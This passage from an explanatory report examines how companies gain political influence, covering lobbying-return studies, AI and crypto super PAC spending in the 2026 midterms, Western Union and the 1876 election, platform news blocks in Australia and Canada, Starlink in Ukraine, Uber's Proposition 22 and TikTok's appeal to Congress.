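The returns are less certain than the small effects because Kang inferred each policy's value from the coalitions' own spending. If companies lobby out of habit, or only because a competitor does, the policies are worth less to them than the model implies. Kang checked her estimates against 27 policies that authorized specific amounts of federal spending, mostly on renewable energy. Those amounts averaged $736 million, close to her estimate of $770 million for policies that directly affect the renewables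 coalition. The similarity is reassuring, although a subsidy's budget is not the same as the recipients' profit.

The model may also underestimate the effect of lobbying. None of the 78 policies that the coalitions ignored became law, though the model predicts that about four would have. Either lobbying matters more than Kang estimates, or lobbyists are good at recognizing hopeless proposals.

Kang studied only policies already introduced in Congress. Lobbyists may have more influence over which proposals are introduced, and she warns that her results do not mean a ban on lobbying would leave policy unchanged.

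### A return of 22,000 percent

Research on taxes has produced much larger figures. A 2004 law let American companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of at most 5.25 percent instead of the normal 35 percent. In *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, Alexander, Mazza and Scholz calculated that companies lobbying for this tax holiday saved more than $220 for every dollar they spent on lobbying. The drug maker Eli Lilly, for example, spent $8.52 million and saved more than $2 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor (2009).

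This calculation assumes the law would not have passed without each company's lobbying. But about 840 companies used the tax holiday, and Congress might well have passed it without Lilly's help. Suppose Lilly's lobbying raised the chance of the law passing by one percentage point. Its expected gain would be 1 percent of $2 billion, or $20 million, a return of about 135 percent on $8.52 million. That is almost the same as Kang's estimates for energy companies, so the two studies may conflict much less than their headline numbers suggest.

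The tax holiday was also an unusual success. A study of a single successful law leaves out the companies that lobbied for tax breaks that never passed and lost everything they spent. Mazza told The Christian Science Monitor that nobody knows whether the return is typical, because the direct benefit of lobbying is usually impossible to estimate.

*Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004* (Chen, Gunny and Ramanna, 2014) used a statistical method meant to separate the effect of lobbying from other differences between companies. It found that an additional $1 million in lobbying was associated with about $32 million in tax savings for the median company. This is a much lower return, but almost no other investment would match it.

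Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons (2009), in *Lobbying and Taxes*, looked beyond this one law to all American companies with public accounts and found that those that spend more on lobbying pay lower tax rates the following year. A 1 percent increase in lobbying appeared to cut the average lobbying company's tax rate by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points. This can't hold for large increases, since a company that pays 35 percent would owe nothing after raising its lobbying budget by 22 to 70 percent. Some of the link may also arise because companies planning to reduce their taxes hire lobbyists and tax advisers at the same time.

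### Political connections and merger reviews

Unlike a tax break, the approval of a merger can directly increase a company's market power. *Political Influence and Merger Antitrust Reviews* (Mehta, Srinivasan and Zhao, 2017) studied mergers between listed American companies from 1998 to 2010. The antitrust agencies must review every merger above a certain size, so the study could include more than the cases that regulators chose to pursue.

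The House and Senate judiciary committees oversee these agencies. Mehta and colleagues found that companies buying another firm got easier and faster reviews if a senior member of one of these committees represented the state or district where they were headquartered. For mergers most likely to harm competition, a typical (one standard deviation) increase in the member's seniority raised the probability of early approval by 12 percent and shortened reviews by about six days.

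If the committee member represented the company being bought, the result depended on whether that company wanted the deal. Friendly mergers had shorter reviews and fewer obstacles, while hostile takeovers had longer reviews and more obstacles. Politicians who only wanted to protect local jobs would have had reason to slow down both.

To test whether the committee members were the cause, the researchers looked at cases where membership changed for reasons that seemed unrelated to mergers. Review outcomes changed too. Powerful members of unrelated committees made no difference.

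This is good evidence that politics affects merger reviews, but weaker evidence that money does. Companies that lobbied or donated more also got better outcomes, but the changes in committee membership tested the effect of having a powerful representative, which a company cannot simply buy. The published version of the study, *The politics of M&A antitrust* (2020), mentions voters' interests and ideology as other reasons politicians intervene.

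Mehta and colleagues also report that buyers' lobbying rose by 46 percent from the year before a merger to the year of the merger. But Cowgill and colleagues found little sign that companies lobby more in the six months before merging. Both findings can be true if much of the increase came after the deal closed.

### The richer side wins about half the time

Most studies of lobbying cover one law or one industry, often chosen because the fight was famous. Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues (2007), in *Does Money Buy Power?*, instead asked randomly chosen lobbyists in Washington to name the last issue they had worked on. This gave them 98 issues, many with hardly any press coverage. The team interviewed more than 300 people and recorded the budgets, lobbyists, donations and allies of everyone who played a major part.

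The side with more resources won between 45 and 56 percent of the time, depending on which resource Leech and colleagues counted. They argue that if money bought influence, the richer side should have won at least 60 percent of the time. But their sample is too small to rule out a 60 percent rate. The side that spent more on lobbying won 52 percent of 64 issues, which is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 64 percent. The study shows that money is far from decisive, but it could have missed a moderate advantage.

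The team's interviews help explain why rich coalitions lose. Around 2000, telephone companies and nearly 100 other groups wanted to abolish a 3 percent telephone tax that dated from the Spanish-American War. No organized group opposed them, and only two House members voted against the repeal bill. The bill then stalled in the Senate because the leaders had other priorities, and by the next session the budget surplus that would have paid for it was gone. In another case, banks wanted to stop credit unions from accepting more members. The banks had far more money, but the credit unions had a small-town image and the support of a federal agency.

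Rich organizations also often oppose each other or side with poor ones. When telephone companies recruited consumer groups to their campaign, the companies brought money and the groups brought public sympathy. Both got the same result, which weakens any link between an organization's wealth and its success.

Resources seem to be more useful for defending a policy than for changing it. Over four years, policy changed on about 40 percent of the issues. The rate was about the same where those who wanted change had far more resources (five of 12 issues), but policy changed on only one of the seven issues where the defenders had far more. These numbers are small, but they fit Kang's finding that opposition works better than support. A *Nature Climate Change* study of the 2009 climate bill also fits that finding. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*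 reports that lobbying was significantly more effective when it came from firms that expected the bill to cost them money.

This matters for dominant companies, which usually have more to lose from a new law than to gain. A company that favors the current rules can win by preventing changes to them, and those rules may be the result of earlier lobbying.

Money can also have indirect effects. Democratic Audit's *For lobbyists, money doesn't buy policy* (2013) describes a survey of nearly 800 lobbyists, which found that richer organizations were not more successful just because they were richer. But they were more likely to use certain tactics associated with success. A statistical comparison that treats these tactics as a separate cause would understate the effect of money.

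The 98 issues predate super PACs. Members of the original team revisit them in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* to ask whether business groups have gained an advantage since then.

### Quiet politics

Companies may win more often when few voters are paying attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2011) studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. These rules matter greatly to managers, but most voters have never thought about them. A politician who overrules the managers gains few votes and risks getting a complicated subject wrong. Culpepper therefore attributes managers' influence to their lobbying capacity and to legislators' deference, rather than to campaign donations.

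Executive pay is different because it angers many voters, which gives politicians a reason to act against managers even if they don't fully understand the details. Culpepper writes in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* that "business power goes down as political salience goes up," where salience is how much attention the public pays to a question.

The theory is hard to test. Companies try to keep some issues out of public view, so low salience can be a result of their power as well as a cause of it. They may also win on a low-salience issue because nobody disagrees with them. And the theory does not predict who will win when two industries disagree, as the banks and the credit unions did.

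Since the book appeared, populist politicians have drawn public attention to more business questions. In a later article, Culpepper concludes that this attention challenges companies, but that quiet politics "seems alive and well."

### Platform rules in Washington and Brussels

In 2022, the United States and the European Union considered similar rules for the largest technology platforms. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have stopped the platforms from favoring their own products over those of businesses that depend on them. The Open App Markets Act would have made Apple and Google allow competing app stores on their phones. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bills by 16 votes to 6 and 20 votes to 2, respectively, but the full Senate never voted on either.

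The EU's Digital Markets Act contains many of the same rules. The European Parliament passed it in July 2022 by 588 votes to 11, even though the industry had lobbied heavily against parts of it. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, estimated in 2021 that technology companies and their associations were spending €97 million a year to lobby the EU.

Quiet politics alone does not explain the difference. Both sets of rules were technical, and few voters on either side of the Atlantic could have described them. If low public attention were enough for business to win, the companies should have won in both places. The argument that Europeans paid more attention would need a measure of attention that does not depend on knowing who won.

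The legislative process explains more. Most bills need 60 of 100 votes to pass the US Senate, and the majority leader decides which bills come up, so American lobbyists only had to keep the two bills from reaching a vote. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, never scheduled a vote on either. In the EU, the Commission writes the proposals, and the Parliament and national governments amend them more often than they reject them, so European lobbyists had to fight mainly over the content of the law.

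Europe also depended less on the companies it was regulating. Five of the first six companies that the Commission placed under the Digital Markets Act were American and the other was Chinese, so European governments had fewer jobs and less tax revenue to lose than the United States did. European companies such as Spotify also wanted the rules.

It is therefore impossible to say how much lobbying contributed to the American outcome. Some Democratic senators also worried that the first bill would make it harder for platforms to remove harmful posts. That concern helped the companies, but they did not necessarily create it. Lobbying may also have weakened the European law, so the law's passage does not prove that lobbying failed there.

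### AI money in the 2026 midterms

Technology companies and investors also try to influence who writes the laws. In the 2026 midterm elections, the main AI political spending networks were Leading the Future, with money from OpenAI's president and investors, and Public First, backed by Anthropic. The two had previously clashed in New York. Leading the Future wanted one national set of AI rules that would override state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the industry's argument that 50 different sets of rules would slow development and give China an advantage.

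AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan. Sledge calculates from federal records that the two super PAC networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. Of that, $21.3 million (42 percent) went to a single primary, for and against Alex Bores.

After Bores lost, both networks became much more cautious. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Among competitive races, Leading the Future spent the most in South Carolina, where it used $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

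The nickname points to a risk of this kind of spending. A lobbyist can work on a bill without voters noticing, but a super PAC has to publish its donors and spending, and opponents can use that information in their own campaigns. The networks seem to have been aware of this. Fortune (2026) found that advertisements from AI and cryptocurrency groups during the Illinois primaries only occasionally mentioned their industries, and focused instead on resisting Trump and supporting liberal policies. The groups were trying to influence an issue that got little public attention by campaigning on ones that got more, but their spending became an issue in the primaries anyway.

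Public First overstated its success when it called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", since the candidate it spent the most on had lost in New York. Stan reports that most of the Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races also lost, but the election went badly for Republicans in general. Graham might have lost without any AI money, and the South Carolina result does not show what effect, if any, the $4.8 million had.

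In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### What a 92 percent win rate hides

The AI networks copied their strategy from Fairshake, a group of super PACs funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake spent $131 million on 71 congressional races in 2024, according to Americans for Financial Reform, an advocacy group critical of the industry. After the 2026 elections, a Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that the group had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent.

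In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), Molly White, a writer who tracks political spending by the crypto and AI industries and often criticizes them, separated the races by how competitive they were. Her total differed slightly from Fairshake's, but her overall picture was very different.

| Type of race | Races | Fairshake's candidate won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was a clear or likely favorite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
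| Competitive | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| All | 92 | 84 | 91% |

Donors can easily achieve a high win rate by giving to candidates who are going to win anyway. In 2024, 96.6 percent of incumbents won reelection, according to the LPE Project, a network of scholars who study law and political economy, so a donor who gave one dollar to every incumbent running would have had a higher win rate than Fairshake.

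Fairshake's record also looks different when measured in dollars instead of races. About half of the $154.5 million it spent supported candidates who lost. The industry's most expensive defeat was in Ohio, where it spent $64 million to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but Brown won.

But White's figures do not measure the effect of the money either. Fairshake's candidates won ten of the 18 competitive races. That was an impressive result if they would have won only six without the group's money, but the money was wasted if they would have won ten anyway. To measure its effect, researchers would need to know how each race stood before the advertising began, and compare it with similar races that Fairshake stayed out of.

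Ohio shows how easy it is to draw the wrong conclusion from a single race. Fairshake took credit when Brown lost his seat in 2024. But Trump won Ohio by about 11 points that year, and Brown lost by fewer than four, so the state's Republican lean could explain the defeat without Fairshake's spending. Brown won in 2026 despite $64 million of opposition, but that was a much better year for Democrats, so his victory does not prove that the opposition had no effect.

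Mueller (2025), in *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?*, found that several of Fairshake's best-known victories came in races where the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a pro-Israel lobby, was also active, so both groups could claim credit for the same wins.

Such money probably has the most effect in primaries. Fewer people vote in them, candidates from the same party often have similar views, and voters can't rely on a party label. Crypto groups spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and runoffs in 2026, and $30.8 million of it supported winners. But they also spent $10.3 million in Illinois trying to defeat Juliana Stratton, who won the Democratic primary for the Senate and then the general election.

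### Spending as a warning to legislators

A super PAC may influence Congress even if it rarely changes an election. According to Sledge, Fairshake's model was to raise a very large fund, punish candidates who opposed the industry's preferred rules, and support allies in both parties. Most legislators would never face an attack, but all would know it was possible.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how spending against one legislator could deter others. Suppose a super PAC spends $10 million against a legislator who sponsored a bill. Fifty others conclude that sponsoring a similar bill would give them a 1 in 10 chance of being attacked next, and that an attack would reduce their chance of reelection by five percentage points. Sponsoring the bill would then lower each one's chance of reelection by half a point on average. That is a small loss, but many bills do even less for a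 politician's career, so one campaign could discourage all fifty.

The threat depends on what legislators believe. If a few public failures persuade them that they would lose only one point in an attack, their expected loss falls from half a point to a tenth of a point. This gives a super PAC a reason to advertise its win rate, however uninformative the figure is. White thinks much of the crypto groups' leverage in Congress came from fear of their dominance, and that the 2026 results have weakened it.

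The legislative record is mixed. In July 2025, months after Fairshake's successes in the 2024 elections, Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which set rules for stablecoins, cryptocurrencies meant to hold a steady value. The crypto industry had wanted the law, and many Democrats voted for it. Fear of Fairshake may have helped it pass, but Trump's support also helped. The industry's more ambitious bill, the Clarity Act, ran into trouble over rules on officials' conflicts of interest, and White wrote in *Issue 107* of her newsletter that it might be dead.

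Politicians may continue to fear the AI industry's election spending despite its defeats. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the midterms, and a legislator thinking about the next primary may remember the millions spent against Bores better than the loss in South Carolina. But the winner of Bores's race promised much the same regulation, so a politician could also conclude that supporting it is safe.

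Researchers could test whether super PACs deter regulation by comparing legislators who face competitive primaries with those whose seats are secure. If super PACs do deter it, legislators with competitive primaries should have become less willing to sponsor AI and crypto bills after Fairshake's victories in 2024, while those in secure seats should have changed little. The gap should then shrink after Brown's win in Ohio.

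## Do firms use control of their services for political ends?

A company that carries the news, ranks search results or provides an army's communications can influence politics through its service, as well as by funding super PACs, which any industry with enough money can do. It can steer the information people see, withhold the service, or urge its users to pressure officials. Steering is much harder to detect than the other two, which happen in public and leave a fairly clear record. Most of the evidence for steering comes from experiments, which can show that a method works but not that a company has used it to win an election.

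### The telegraph and the election of 1876

Many popular histories claim that the telegraph monopoly made Rutherford B. Hayes U.S. president. By 1866 Western Union controlled more than 90 percent of the American telegraph business. The Associated Press (AP), a coalition of regional newspaper associations, sent national news to papers across the country over Western Union's wires. Contemporaries called the pair "a double-headed monopoly" (Blondheim, *Rehearsal for media regulation*).

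Western Union and the Associated Press (AP) had a formal alliance. Lasar (2011) writes that AP received exclusive access to the wires and promised never to support a competing telegraph company. Newspapers that subscribed to AP could not use any other news service, and a paper that publicly criticized AP risked losing its membership. In 1874 a Senate investigation concluded that Western Union had bound AP to oppose its competitors and had then cited the newspapers' columns as evidence that nobody wanted a change.

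Western Union and the Associated Press (AP) both leaned Republican. Republican governments had given railroad and telegraph companies huge amounts of land, and the Union Army had built many of the lines that Western Union later owned. William Henry Smith, who ran AP's western branch, was a former Republican official from Ohio and a close friend of Rutherford B. Hayes, the state's governor.

On election night, Hayes's Democratic opponent, Samuel Tilden, led by about 250,000 votes and seemed to have won comfortably. But Republicans still controlled the boards that certified the vote in Florida, Louisiana and South Carolina, and these boards could throw out ballots from places with fraud or intimidation. The three states and one disputed vote from Oregon made up 20 electoral votes, and Hayes needed all of them to win by 185 to 184. Congress set up a commission of eight Republicans and seven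 Democrats, which gave him all 20.

In *America's First Lesson in the Power and Peril of Concentrated Control*, an excerpt from his book *The Master Switch*, Wu (2013) argues that Hayes might never have become president if Western Union had not secretly shown his campaign the Democrats' telegrams. Some parts of this story are much better supported than others.

Historians have good evidence that AP's coverage favored Hayes. *News Over the Wires* (Blondheim, 1994) describes the coverage as strongly pro-Republican, even while AP was cultivating a reputation for objectivity. According to Wu, AP repeatedly ran stories about Hayes's honesty, left out his scandals and declined to run positive stories about Tilden.

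Smith also clearly worked for Hayes behind the scenes. *Disputed Election*, a chapter of Hoogenboom's (1995) biography of Hayes, describes how Smith met a Tennessee newspaper editor who hoped to win southern Democrats over to Hayes, and kept Hayes informed of the editor's efforts. Smith also corresponded with Charles Farwell, a rich Chicago merchant who probably paid to influence the Louisiana board. But Smith could have done all this without a telegraph monopoly.

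The claim about the Democrats' telegrams is weaker. Lasar says that Western Union passed them to Smith during the months of dispute, and that Smith relayed what he learned to Hayes's advisers. According to History News Network, Western Union instead leaked a telegram to the pro-Hayes *New York Times* on election night, revealing that the Democrats were unsure of victory. But Lasar writes that worried Democrats contacted the *Times* themselves to ask for the latest results, in which case Western Union had nothing to leak. Hoogenboom's account of that night doesn't involve a leak either. He writes that a Republican general, Daniel Sickles, stopped at the party's nearly deserted headquarters, saw from the returns that Hayes could still win, and telegraphed Republicans in the doubtful states before the editor of the *Times* arrived.

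Western Union may still have passed on telegrams later. The sociologist Paul Starr, interviewed in WNYC Studios' *Creation of the Media*, also believes the monopoly helped tip the election. But neither Wu nor Lasar identifies a decision that Hayes's side made because of an intercepted message.

In public, Western Union defended its customers' privacy. Jepsen (2014), in *Reversing The Whispering Gallery of Dionysius*, recounts that a Democratic House committee demanded Republican telegrams from Louisiana, while a Republican Senate committee demanded Democratic ones about Oregon. William Orton, the company's president, resisted both demands until the House threatened to imprison the company's executive committee. Western Union then handed over about 3,000 telegrams. In 1878, when Hayes had been president for over a year, the *New York Tribune* published coded messages which proved that Democratic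 agents had tried to buy electoral votes. Many people assumed that the messages came from the telegrams handed to Congress.

Orton's resistance does not clear the company, since it could have refused Congress and still helped a friend in private. But even if the leak happened, it might not have decided the election. The Louisiana board threw out 15,000 votes, 13,000 of them Democratic, which turned Tilden's lead of 6,300 into a victory for Hayes. Hayes won the presidency by one electoral vote, and Holt (2006), in *Another Look at the Election of 1876*, points out that Tilden would have won if Colorado, with its three electoral votes, had not become a state three months before the election. Many things could have changed so close a result, and Wu himself calls Western Union's network just one factor.

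The alliance between Western Union and the Associated Press (AP) left better evidence of its efforts to protect its own business than of its influence on the presidency. When the reformer Henry George tried to start a newspaper in San Francisco in 1879, AP refused to let him join. He then tried to set up a news service, and Western Union cut him off from the only telegraph line to the West. Reformers demanded a government-backed competitor to Western Union for years, but Congress waited until 1910 to define the telegraph as a common carrier, which must serve all customers on equal terms. Newspapers friendly to the alliance may have contributed to the delay, though nobody has measured how much.

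### Did telegraphed news change how people voted?

In *The Electric Telegraph, News Coverage and Political Participation*, Wang (2023) studied an earlier period, 1840 to 1852, when the telegraph was new and Western Union had no monopoly. Only big-city daily papers could afford telegraphed news from Washington, and small-town weeklies copied it from them. Wang therefore measured how far each county was from the nearest daily paper with a telegraph connection to Washington, and how turnout changed as the network grew.

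When that distance fell by about 260 miles, turnout in presidential elections rose by about 3.2 percentage points. Small-town papers also printed more national political news. But Wang found little evidence that either party gained a larger share of the vote, or that members of Congress voted differently.

Faster news thus seems to have brought out both parties' supporters about equally. AP's slant in 1876 could still have done harm, because by then many papers printed the same AP reports, whereas in the 1840s editors of rival papers could each interpret the news from Washington in their own way. To measure the effect of that slant, researchers would have to compare places where most papers belonged to AP with similar places where most did not.

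### Experiments with search rankings

A search engine can influence voters by changing which pages they read first. Epstein and Robertson (2015), in *The search engine manipulation effect*, tested this on 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. In the American experiments, participants used a mock search engine to read about two candidates for prime minister of Australia, whom most of them did not know. Everyone had access to the same pages, but one group saw pages favoring the first candidate at the top, another saw pages favoring the second, and a control group saw a mixture.

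Biased rankings increased the number of people who intended to vote for the favored candidate by 20 percent or more, for example from 50 people in 100 before the search to 60 afterwards. Few participants noticed the bias, and even fewer did when the researchers disguised it by placing one page about the other candidate near the top. The effect was smaller in India, where the participants were about to vote in a real election and already knew the candidates.

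The experiments probably exaggerate what Google could do in a campaign. Participants got all their information from one search session and stated their preference right afterwards, while real voters also hear from friends, television and the candidates. More importantly, the researchers created the biased rankings themselves, so the results are not evidence of Google's intentions. Google has said it never changed its rankings to manipulate political opinion. *The Economist* compared a year of Google's news results with the predictions of a model based on outlets' accuracy and audience, and in 2019 reported no evidence that Google favored the left.

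The best-documented case of a search engine steering its users had a commercial purpose rather than a political one. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own shopping service above competing ones in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024.

### Facebook's voting message

On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook ran an experiment on about 61 million American users. Almost all of them saw a message at the top of their feed encouraging them to vote, with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and pictures of friends who had clicked it. About 600,000 saw the same message without their friends' pictures, and another 600,000 saw no message.

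In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) used public voting records to compare turnout among these groups. People who saw the message with their friends' pictures were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than those who saw no message. The message without pictures had no effect. Bond and colleagues estimate that the message produced about 340,000 additional votes, including those of people who voted because a friend had seen it.

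Facebook meant to raise turnout, but it showed the message to everyone regardless of party. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain warned in *Engineering an Election* (2014) that the company could instead show such a message only to people likely to support its preferred candidate. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. If a message raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, showing it to about 140,000 supporters of one candidate could produce that many votes. Nobody has found evidence that Facebook has targeted a message this way, but outsiders would have trouble noticing if it did, because each user sees only their own feed.

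### X's feed

X, formerly Twitter, offers its users two feeds. One shows posts from accounts they follow, in chronological order, and the other shows posts that an algorithm predicts will interest them. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to one of the two feeds for seven weeks in 2023.

Users who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved to the right on several current questions. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans emphasized, such as inflation and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable. They were also 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. But their party identification did not change.

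Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after the switch. An algorithm may therefore continue to influence what someone sees long after they turn it off.

The experiment does not show whether anyone at X wanted this result. An algorithm that promotes whatever gets the most attention could favor one side by accident. In 2021, before Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company's own researchers found that its algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians more than left-leaning ones in six of seven countries. The effect may also be specific to X. When researchers gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election, the change had no detectable effect on their political attitudes.

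There is better evidence that Twitter deliberately increased the reach of Musk's own posts. In February 2023 the newsletter *Platformer* reported, based on interviews with employees and internal documents, that engineers had multiplied their reach by 1,000 after a post by President Biden about the Super Bowl got more views than Musk's. Musk seems to have been annoyed about the size of his audience rather than planning a campaign. But the next year he used the same account to support Trump, so a change made for personal reasons can become politically valuable later.

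### Blocking the news in Australia

In early 2021 the Australian parliament was about to pass the News Media Bargaining Code, which would make large platforms negotiate payments to news publishers. If the two sides could not agree, an arbitrator would choose one of their final offers. Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. On February 18, Facebook blocked Australians from seeing or sharing news on its platform.

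Facebook also blocked pages belonging to health departments, emergency services and charities, which it called a mistake. In 2022 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that whistleblowers had accused the company of deliberately making the block broad to gain leverage. The company denied this.

Five days after the block began, the government agreed to amend the bill. The minister would have to consider a platform's existing deals with publishers and give the platform a month's notice before applying the code to it. The parties would also have to try mediation before arbitration. Parliament passed the amended code that week, and Facebook restored the news.

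The timing makes it very likely that the block led to these amendments, since the government had been negotiating with Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, throughout. But Facebook did not defeat the law, and by late 2022 it and Google had signed more than 30 agreements with Australian publishers. The amendments mostly let the companies choose whom to pay and how much, without an arbitrator.

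### Blocking the news in Canada

Canada passed a similar law, the Online News Act, in June 2023. Meta, formerly Facebook, had threatened to block news there too. This time the government did not give Meta what it wanted. Meta began blocking news in August and kept the block in place.

Google used the same threat to bargain. *Canada's News Bargaining Code* (Crabbe-Field and Sivarajah) describes how Google tested a news block on a small percentage of users and lobbied heavily for amendments. Google won a limit on its payments and the right to make one deal with a collective instead of negotiating with each publisher. The government had estimated that Google would owe about C$172 million a year under its draft rules, but settled for C$100 million. Google did not get everything it wanted, since the law kept a modified ban on giving some publishers an unfair advantage.

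| | What the company did | What the company gained | What happened to publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook in Australia | Blocked news for about a week in 2021 | Amendments that made arbitration less likely | Several got paid, but Meta announced in 2024 that it would not renew its deals |
| Google in Canada | Threatened a block and tested it | Lower payments and a single deal | They share C$100 million a year |
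| Meta in Canada | Has blocked news since August 2023 | No payments under the law | They lost most of their audience on Facebook and Instagram |

Parker, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Old News, New Reality*, measured the effects of Meta's block after a year. National and local Canadian news outlets had lost 85 percent of their engagement (likes, comments and shares) on Facebook and Instagram, and 43 percent of their engagement on social media overall. If engagement on other platforms stayed about the same, Facebook and Instagram had supplied roughly half of the total before the block. Canadians saw an estimated 11 million fewer news posts a day.

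Of 713 local outlets that had been active on social media, 212 had stopped posting. Some stopped for reasons other than the block. The publisher Métro Média, for example, closed 17 community newspapers in the month the block began, after years of decline across the industry.

Meta lost much less. According to Reuters, Canadians spent about as much time on Facebook in the first weeks of the block as they had before it. This supports the company's claim that news matters little to its business. However, Crabbe-Field and Sivarajah say that existing research contradicts that claim and that platforms have refused to share the data needed to settle it. Google had more to lose, because people expect a search engine to find news.

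Canada's parliament passed the law despite Meta's threat, but the law applied only to platforms that carry news, so Meta blocked news and avoided paying. When wildfires forced tens of thousands of Canadians from their homes in August 2023, Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, accused Meta of putting profits ahead of safety, but the company kept the block in place.

Voters also had little reason to pressure either side, because only 22 percent of Canadians knew about the block a year after it began. At that point, 36 percent of Facebook and Instagram users still reported seeing news there, often as screenshots, so Parker and colleagues argue that Meta may still be subject to the law.

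In October 2024 the Canadian regulator exempted Google from the law's bargaining rules for five years in return for its annual payment, so the law has survived more as a fund than as a system of bargaining. In August 2025 Prime Minister Mark Carney suggested his government might reconsider the law, partly because of the harm to local news.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink is a satellite internet service owned by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Starlink became essential to the Ukrainian army, which had no comparable alternative. This gave Musk influence over a military at war that few private citizens have ever had.

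In September 2022, Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet near Crimea with explosive sea drones guided through Starlink, but the drones lost their connection. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage near the coast. Musk replied that there had never been coverage there, and that he had refused an emergency request to turn it on. Isaacson accepted this correction. In both versions, Musk made the decision. He said he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major escalation of the war.

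A second incident is disputed. In July 2025, Reuters reported that Musk had ordered a shutdown in parts of Ukraine during a counteroffensive in late September 2022, and that Ukrainian troops suddenly lost communications. It cited three people familiar with the order. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

Refusing to extend a service is less drastic than cutting off people who already rely on it, and no company has to support every military operation its customers plan. But even in the version Musk accepts, his decision meets the definition of political power, since it prevented a government from doing something it had decided to do.

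Governments may have tried to use the same leverage. In February 2025, Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting Ukraine off from Starlink while pressing it to sign a deal on minerals. Musk denied this. If the report is right, officials were using a company's market position for their own ends, as the theory that politicians capture firms would predict.

### Uber's appeal to voters

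In 2019 California passed a law that would make companies like Uber treat many of their drivers as employees, with rights such as a minimum wage and unemployment insurance. The companies wrote an alternative, Proposition 22, and put it on the November 2020 ballot. It would keep drivers as independent contractors but give them some benefits, including guaranteed minimum earnings for the time they spent on rides.

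After a judge ordered Uber and Lyft to comply with the 2019 law, both threatened to suspend service in California. A higher court gave them more time hours before the deadline. Uber used the threat of leaving to persuade voters to pass the proposition, according to Good Authority. Its app also told riders that they would face higher prices and longer waits if the proposition failed. Together, the companies spent about $205 million, around ten times as much as their opponents.

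Proposition 22 passed with about 59 percent of the vote. No one can say how much the app contributed, because voters saw the companies' television advertisements at the same time. The threat to leave was at least plausible, and it affected many people who could vote on the question.

The companies also made Proposition 22 hard to reverse by requiring a seven-eighths majority in both chambers of the legislature to amend it. Gratton and Lee recommend supermajority requirements to stop companies from turning voters against a regulation, but here the companies used one to protect themselves from regulation. Even so, a 2025 law gave drivers the right to unionize, though they remain contractors.

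### TikTok's appeal to Congress

In March 2024, Congress considered a bill that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. On the morning of a committee vote on the bill, TikTok showed many of its 170 million American users a full-screen message warning of a "shutdown". TikTok asked for their zip code and then offered to call their representative. Congressional offices received so many calls that some switched off their phones.

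The committee approved the bill 50 to 0 that afternoon. The House passed it 352 to 65 six days later, and it became law in April as part of a foreign aid package.

TikTok's appeal backfired mainly because it seemed to confirm the case for the bill. Supporters of the bill feared that the Chinese government could use TikTok to influence Americans, and the company had just used it to prompt a flood of calls to Congress within hours. Members also noticed that many of the callers were children, who couldn't vote. By contrast, Uber's message about prices and waiting times did not support its opponents' accusation that it exploited drivers.

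TikTok also had less time than Uber and fewer ways to offer a compromise. Uber campaigned for months and offered drivers some benefits. TikTok had spent years negotiating with the government over data security, but in its message to users it asked them only to stop the bill. Uber needed a majority of voters, while TikTok had to persuade politicians who had already heard classified warnings about it.

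In surveys by the Pew Research Center, support for a TikTok ban fell from 50 percent of American adults in March 2023 to 32 percent in the summer of 2024, so unpopularity does not explain the company's defeat. Culpepper and Thelen's theory of platform power implies that elected politicians would be wary of angering so many users. National security seems to have mattered more to them, at least until they had to enforce the law. Trump had tried to ban TikTok in his first term, but came to see it as a way to reach young voters, and postponed enforcement when he returned to office in January 2025.

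Google had no such security problem in Australia, where it also used its services to lobby people against the news code. Parliament still passed the code, and the platforms won changes to it only after threatening to withdraw their services. An appeal to users may do little unless they expect to lose something soon.

### What companies wanted, and when they got it

In most of these cases, the company was trying to influence rules about its own business. Facebook and Google did not want to pay publishers, Uber did not want to employ its drivers, and ByteDance did not want to sell TikTok. Western Union and AP used their alliance mainly to keep out competitors.

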